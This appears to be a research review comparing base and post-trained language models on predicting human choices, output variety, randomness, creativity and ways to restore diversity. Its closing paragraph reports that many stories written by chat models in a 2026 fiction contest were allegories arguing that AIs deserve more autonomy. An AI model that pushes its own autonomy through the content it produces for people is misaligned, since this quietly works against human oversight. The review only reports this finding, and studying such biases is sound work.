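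*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports that Suh and colleagues (2025) found tuned models far worse than base models at predicting public opinion without examples. But tuned models did at least as well as their base models on Plečko and colleagues' survey questions. Those questions were largely about facts, and tuning may well affect performance on questions of fact and opinion differently.

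### Where chat models predict people better

Shapira and colleagues' own experiment is the most informative, because whether base or tuned models predict people better depends on the task. They tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round. In another, a seller who profits from every sale describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds. They gave each model the record of the game up to a decision and correlated the probability it assigned to each choice with what the person did.

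| Setting | Comparisons won by base models | Comparisons won by tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models' lead in the longer games didn't depend on the prompt format. They still won about five times as often whether both models received plain text or both received the chat template. But every prompt ended with the start of a structured record that lacked only the decision, and with looser endings the base models' probability for the permitted answers fell from about 90% to under 10%. The researchers also excluded about half of the comparisons, because at least one model gave the permitted answers too little probability or neither model predicted people well.

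Shapira and colleagues think that tuned models predict what people ought to do. In the one-round games, the tuned models' predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41) than the base models' did (0.28). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games were also fairly close to the equilibrium, so the bias toward it helped the tuned models' predictions. The bias hurt their predictions in longer games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. If tuning had damaged the models generally, their predictions would have been worse in both kinds of game.

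The results by round suggest a second explanation. In the first round of the bargaining game, tuned models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. By then the prompt contains some of the player's earlier decisions, and pretraining trains a network to continue a record in the manner of whoever produced it. The transcripts in Psych-201 also contain each participant's earlier responses. Base models may therefore be better mainly at picking up one person's habits from a record, and not at predicting people in general. Shapira and colleagues do not establish which feature of the longer games explains the base models' advantage.

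A description of a person does not replace a record of their behavior. When Binz and colleagues added participants' age, nationality, education and similar details to the prompt, the predictions of both base and chat models hardly changed.

### A better predictor, and for whom

In all these results the base model is the better predictor. That advantage is useful to an economist who wants to simulate a negotiation, a psychologist who wants to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone, or a forecaster who needs well-calibrated probabilities, but it makes little difference to someone who wants a contract summarised.

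For many requests, predicting what people would write is even a disadvantage, because people are often wrong. In the GPT-4 report, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions and familiar phrases, but it improved a great deal after RLHF. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The saying that you can't is a good prediction of what people write, but the tuned GPT-4 correctly answered that you can.

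Someone who wants to simulate people would do best to start from a base model and tune it on human behaviour, rather than use it untuned. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama model they had fine-tuned on an earlier collection of psychology experiments. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better than its starting model by 0.28 standard deviations, a gain about twice the size of the loss from ordinary post-training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that chat models write longer and less varied replies than people do, and that training them on human replies removes much of the difference. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the leading commercial chat models were best at predicting individuals, while models trained on behavioural data did well at matching the spread of responses in a group.

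## Whether tuning reduces variety, randomness and originality

A tuned model often gives nearly the same response each time, even when many different ones would do. Researchers call this mode collapse. Janus drew attention to it in November 2022 with *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which compares OpenAI's base model davinci with the tuned model text-davinci-002.

When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer to this question, even at a temperature of 1. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When Janus edited the reply partway through and let the model continue, the text usually returned to the same ending, that it is up to the individual to decide. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

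Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 0.001. At a temperature of 2, the sensible alternatives rise to only about 4% in total, while the nonsensical tokens rise to 85%.

Janus first blamed RLHF for the collapse in text-davinci-002, then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that its raters had given top marks. A reply on the same forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that the collapse was stronger in text-davinci-002 than in a model trained with RLHF, and that RLHF models' outputs were sometimes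 more varied than a base model's.

### Why tuning might narrow a model

A reward model scores one response at a time, so ten different good jokes score no higher than the best joke told ten times. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model favours keeping the other jokes. Developers often want this consistency. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, users would rather hear "probably" every time than "yes" four times out of five.

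Fine-tuning on highly rated outputs can have the same effect without any reinforcement learning. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are cautious and half are blunt, and raters give top marks to 90% of the cautious ones and 30% of the blunt ones. Cautious answers then make up 75% of the training examples. If the developer repeats the process with the new model, cautious answers make up 90%.

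Raters may also simply like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked equally correct and found that the raters tended to judge the response with the higher probability under a base model as more helpful. They represent this as a bonus in the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(base model's probability of the response)

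Putting this into the formula for the penalised reward gives:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Among equally good responses, training therefore raises the base probabilities to a power greater than 1, as power sampling does. For example, four equally good jokes might have base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is three times β, the power is 4, and the probabilities become about 0.72, 0.23, 0.05 and 0.003, so the fourth joke almost disappears even if raters don't dislike it.

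Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. These estimates show that the bias exists, but they don't measure how strong the sharpening is in practice, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response.

The demonstrations in SFT can also share a style, especially if one or two models wrote most of them.

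### Random numbers and games

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) is the most direct comparison of base and tuned models. It tests the Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, against four versions tuned from it: Meta's own chat model, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO, and after the full recipe, which ends with reinforcement learning.

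Researchers first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned models chose 7 far more often than any other number, and Meta's chat model chose it most of the time. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference. People also favour 7 when asked for a random number.

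When asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models spread their answers more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tülu versions were closer to an even spread than the base model. This was partly because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from 11 numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 sequences, but every tuned model most often produced sequences with no repeats. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random draws do.

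West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities for its next move and always played whatever beat the most likely one. Against this program, a model that plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each will lose 50% of rounds and win 25%. In hide and seek, the program searched the spot where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

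| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

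The base model did best in every column, and SFT usually did less harm than the later stages of tuning. The tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-Instruct was almost completely predictable in some rounds.

These differences are large, but the opponent is unrealistically strong, since nobody playing against a chatbot can see its probabilities. A chat model with tools can also call a random-number generator, which produces better randomness than any base model. Even without tools, the wording of the prompt matters. Janus got a fairly even spread of numbers from text-davinci-002 by having it imitate a Python interpreter, and with that prompt it did better than davinci. So the results matter most where no simple tool can supply the variety, as in fiction.

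### Poems about coffee

For their last test, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model write four-line poems on everyday topics. They held contests on four of the topics, with five poems from each model. Crowd workers compared random pairs of poems, judging in separate sets of comparisons which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred.

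| Contests won by a poem from | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu, full recipe | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about adenosine, receptors and neurotransmitters, while the tuned models wrote about rich aromas and the morning. Preference for a poem correlated with its pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) and hardly at all with its originality (−0.08), so developers who train on such preferences will get pleasant poems.

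The sample is small. If all three models were equally likely to win each contest, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four for originality. Each contest also had only 60 comparisons for 15 poems, so each poem appeared in eight on average, and the choice of a single winner is rather noisy.

The preference results fit the argument about variance that defenders of base models make. The base model's poems had the worst median rank, 10.5 out of 15, but one of them won a contest.

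### Simulated populations

Researchers who want to replace survey participants with language models need another kind of variety, between simulated people, because real people associate different things with the same word. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked models which colour they associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". They simulated 150 people and took two answers per word from each. In some conditions, they gave each simulated person an age, job and home town.

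Murthy and colleagues use two answers from each person to separate disagreement between people from one person's indecision. If everyone shares the same vague idea of what colour obligation is, one person's two answers will differ about as much as two people's answers do. If people have different ideas, each person's answers will vary less than the group's. The score is the average gap between these two kinds of variation, divided by √2. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model came near that.

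Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average. A second task asked questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. In that task, preference tuning lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population held more than one concept of a word by 0.08. Among people, this probability is 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Invented biographies were of limited use, and adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt increased variety more.

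The study offers limited evidence about base models. Nine of the ten models had gone through instruction tuning, and the researchers left the tenth, the base version of Llama 2, out of the results because it gave so many invalid answers. The study therefore mostly compares models before and after preference training. It finds that this training causes a modest loss, on top of a much larger shortfall that all the models share.

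### Which stage narrows the output

In Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the researchers followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its published checkpoints. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the responses were in meaning, using a separate model that turns each text into a list of numbers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored:

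| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning version's SFT examples, while the chat version's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this explains why SFT reduced variety more in the reasoning version. The chat version's SFT started from the reasoning version as it stood after SFT and restored some of the lost variety, which is good evidence that the choice of examples matters. DPO then reduced variety more in the chat version, probably because it had more left.

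RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning with automatic checks can preserve most variety, at least over a short training run. But the RL-Zero models improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in a single try, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

Other studies differ on the size of each stage's effect. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more (25.6%) than SFT did (14.9%). *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a steady decline through SFT, DPO and RLVR on two sets of open-ended prompts.

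*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) measured how surprising each token in a set of short stories was to a base model from another family. After SFT, OLMo 2's stories were 9.2% less surprising than its base model's. The drop was 24.9% for Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. DPO didn't make the stories any less surprising than SFT had.

However, SFT doesn't have to reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's output can be less or more varied than the text it should match, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning can correct both errors.

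### A base model that says "Sure!"

Some of the sameness may come from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models complete metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

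They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that involved none of the five topics. For most topics, the tuned model favoured one image, even though that image was not in the fine-tuning data. Adding a single example that compared time to a river made rivers even more common, but adding one that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify such habits but not introduce them. This claim is too strong, because the model did learn an implausible image for time once the example appeared five to seven times. Their base models are also recent enough to have been trained on a good deal of chatbot text. The friendly opening marks the text as an assistant's, and a base model may have learned from the web how assistants write. Still, if four words can produce the collapse, it doesn't require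 changing the weights, and a base model's variety depends on the prompt not sounding like a chatbot.

### Variety that nobody wants back

Different wrong answers also count as variety, so Karouzos and colleagues measured it again among correct responses only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the loss in variety remained, so nearly all of what was lost had been failed programs. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, which is consistent with the narrowing of solutions after RLVR. On IFEval, where many different texts can satisfy an instruction, 83% remained.

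The trade-off is clearest in stories, which have no correct answer. The base model's 16 responses to a story prompt contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, while the tuned models' responses contained about 2.6. But a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

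The comparison is a little unfair to the base model, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, while the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Although the content of the tuned models' stories became more alike, their wording was more varied than the base model's, possibly because base models produce repetitive text at low temperatures.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested small models as judges and found little sign that tuning increased their preference for predictable stories. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. When asked which text was "more creative", one tuned judge chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time, but every judge passed the same check when asked which was "better". Creativity scores from small judge models are therefore close to worthless, though their judgments of quality may be usable.

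The reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 78% of the base model's variety on a set of prompts about contested values, where the loss is harder to excuse because people legitimately disagree.

### Getting variety back

The simplest remedy is to ask for several responses at once. In Zhang and colleagues' version, Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a chat model for five responses and the probability of each. The prompt tells the model to sample at random either from everything it might say or only from the less likely responses. They argue that a model whose responses have become less varied gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but gives a typical distribution of jokes when asked for a distribution, and that this resembles what it learned in pretraining.

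In one example, the model had to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye,". Three ordinary requests all produced stories in which a woman called Elara has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. On poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO, ordinary requests kept 23.8% of the base model's variety and Verbalized Sampling kept 66.8%. These figures come from automatic comparisons of meaning. People who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) noticed a smaller difference:

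| | One at a time | A list of five | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gives nearly all of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them within 100 answers when asked for everything, and 87.2% when the same kind of prompt also asked for probabilities. So the stated probabilities may help with poems and stories, but much of the gain seems to come from asking for a list.

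Karouzos and colleagues argue that changing how a model is used can't restore its variety alone, because turning off the reasoning model's written reasoning didn't do so. But they didn't try asking for a list of responses. If a prompt can bring back two-thirds of the base model's variety, tuning can't have erased all of it. Losing the other third may not matter much, since some of the base model's variety comes from poems that are bad.

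Developers can also train for variety. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO favours good responses that are also rare, CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness, and Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs for the same task.

### Fiction by recent models

There seems to be no blind comparison from 2026 in which people read fiction or poetry by current base and chat models. West and Potts's poems come from models released in 2024, and Karouzos and colleagues used a model as the judge. The closest recent work compares chat models with people. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 trained writers and 131 other readers judged passages without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers preferred the AI's passages when the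 researchers had fine-tuned the model on an author's complete works. A chat model's usual prose is therefore a poor guide to what it can write after a little more training, though this doesn't tell us how its base model would have done.

A 2026 contest for AI-written fiction gives some idea of what current models can do with a lot of human guidance. According to The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, Gwern thought the best entries were worth reading and, with careful editing, might be worth rereading. The prompts produced stories as different as urban horror, martial-arts comedy and fairy tales.

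But a large fraction of the stories turned out to be allegories about AI, typically about how powerless AIs are and why they deserve more autonomy. Most of the judges hadn't noticed this while reading, according to comments by Gwern quoted in Hacker News' *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*. Gwern suspects that small biases in the chatbots' personalities add up over many rounds of writing until very different stories converge on the same few themes. If so, newer chat models may have become much more varied in genre and style while still repeating themes, which a reader would notice only after several stories. Whether their base models would do the same is unknown, because the developers haven't released them.
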